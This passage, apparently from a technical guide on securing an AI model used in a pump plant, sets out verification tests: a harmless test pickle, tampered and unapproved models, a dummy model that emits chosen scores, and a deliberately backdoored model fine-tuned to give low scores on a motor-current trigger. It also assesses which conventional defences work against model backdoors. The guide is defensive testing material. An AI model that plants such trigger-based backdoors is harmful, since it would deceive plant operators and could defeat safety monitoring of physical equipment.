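Public summaries of SR 3.3, the clause on verifying that security functions work, describe several tests besides the EICAR antivirus file, such as trying to log in without permission and sending harmless traffic that a network sensor should flag. At SL 4, components must allow such tests during normal operation. According to the summaries, these tests can have side effects and may not suit safety systems.

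CENELEC's draft removes the component version of SR 3.3. The system version would remain in part 3-3, so the pump plant would still need to test the whole system, but a server supplier might no longer have to help with those tests. The owner can require the necessary test functions in the purchase contract.

A model needs several test items because each control responds to something different.

| Test item | Expected result |
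|---|---|
| A harmless test pickle | The scanner raises an alarm, and the loader refuses the file |
| An approved model with one byte changed | The server refuses it and reports a failed hash check |
| A harmless model that nobody has approved | The server refuses it |
| A dummy model that gives whatever scores the tester chooses | The limiter and the fallback respond correctly |
| A deliberately backdoored model | The plant's backdoor detector, if it has one, raises an alarm |

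A **test pickle** is the closest counterpart to EICAR. EICAR works because antivirus companies agreed to flag the same short, harmless text. Makers of model scanners do not appear to have agreed on a test pickle, so the owner has to write one, such as the one in the section on scanners that prints a word. The scanner may stop flagging it when the scanner's lists change, so the owner should repeat the test after each update.

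The pickle can also test the loader, but the pump server would reject the file at the hash check before it reached the loader. On a spare server, the tester can add the pickle's hash to the allowlist for the test and then remove it. Each of the other layers also needs a test in which a bad file reaches it, because a control that never receives one may have been broken for years without anyone noticing.

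The tester can check containment with a dummy model instead of training a backdoor into a real one, because the limiter does not depend on why a score is wrong. The dummy is a small program that outputs scores the tester chooses, such as 0 for every pump, 1 for every pump, NaN or a rapidly changing score. It can also output nothing. CISA advises testing AI systems first on equipment built for the purpose and later on more realistic equipment outside production. For the pumps, this could mean a real controller connected to a simulated pump.

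One of these tests should combine a score of 0 with rising vibration to see whether the disagreement alarm sounds. The tester then needs to confirm that the vibration switch stops a real pump, ideally during planned maintenance while the other three pumps are running.

To make a backdoored test model, the engineer can fine-tune a copy of the pump model to give a low score whenever a chosen pattern appears in the motor current. The plant can use this copy to check that a backdoor detector runs on its kind of model and that the detector's alarm reaches someone. It also gives the staff a realistic case to investigate.

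A pass would be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the engineer makes ten such models and the detector finds all ten. The detector could still miss 26% of similar backdoors, because the chance of finding ten in a row would then be

0.74¹⁰ = 0.05

or one in 20. That figure applies only to backdoors made in the same way, and an attacker would probably choose a different method and trigger.

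The test model is also a hazard, because if someone installed it by mistake, it would still pass ordinary tests. The plant should keep it on an isolated computer, label it clearly and never put its hash on the production allowlist. An owner with no backdoor detector has little reason to make a test model, since it can test everything else with the dummy model.

### Which conventional defences transfer

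"Fully" means that the defence does the same job for a model as for a program, with the same weaknesses.

| Defence | Transfers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash checks | Fully | Any changed weight changes the hash |
| Allowlisting of files | Fully | It refuses unapproved models of any kind |
| Blocking outbound connections | Fully | It does not depend on what the server runs |
| An independent trip | Fully | It does not use the model |
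| Scanning | In part | It finds dangerous instructions, not backdoors in weights |
| Digital signatures | In part | Fine-tuning and rounding break the publisher's signature |
| Sandboxing | In part | It confines code but lets wrong scores out |
| Updating | In part | Scanners and loaders get fixes, but backdoors have no signatures to distribute |
| Rollback | In part | Earlier versions may share the fault |
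| Data Execution Prevention | In part | It hinders attacks on faulty loaders only |
| Malware signatures for known backdoors | Does not transfer | The same backdoor can have countless sets of weights |
| Reading the code to see what it does | Does not transfer | Individual weights have no readable meaning |
| Removing the infection and keeping the rest | Does not transfer | A trained backdoor has no clear boundary |
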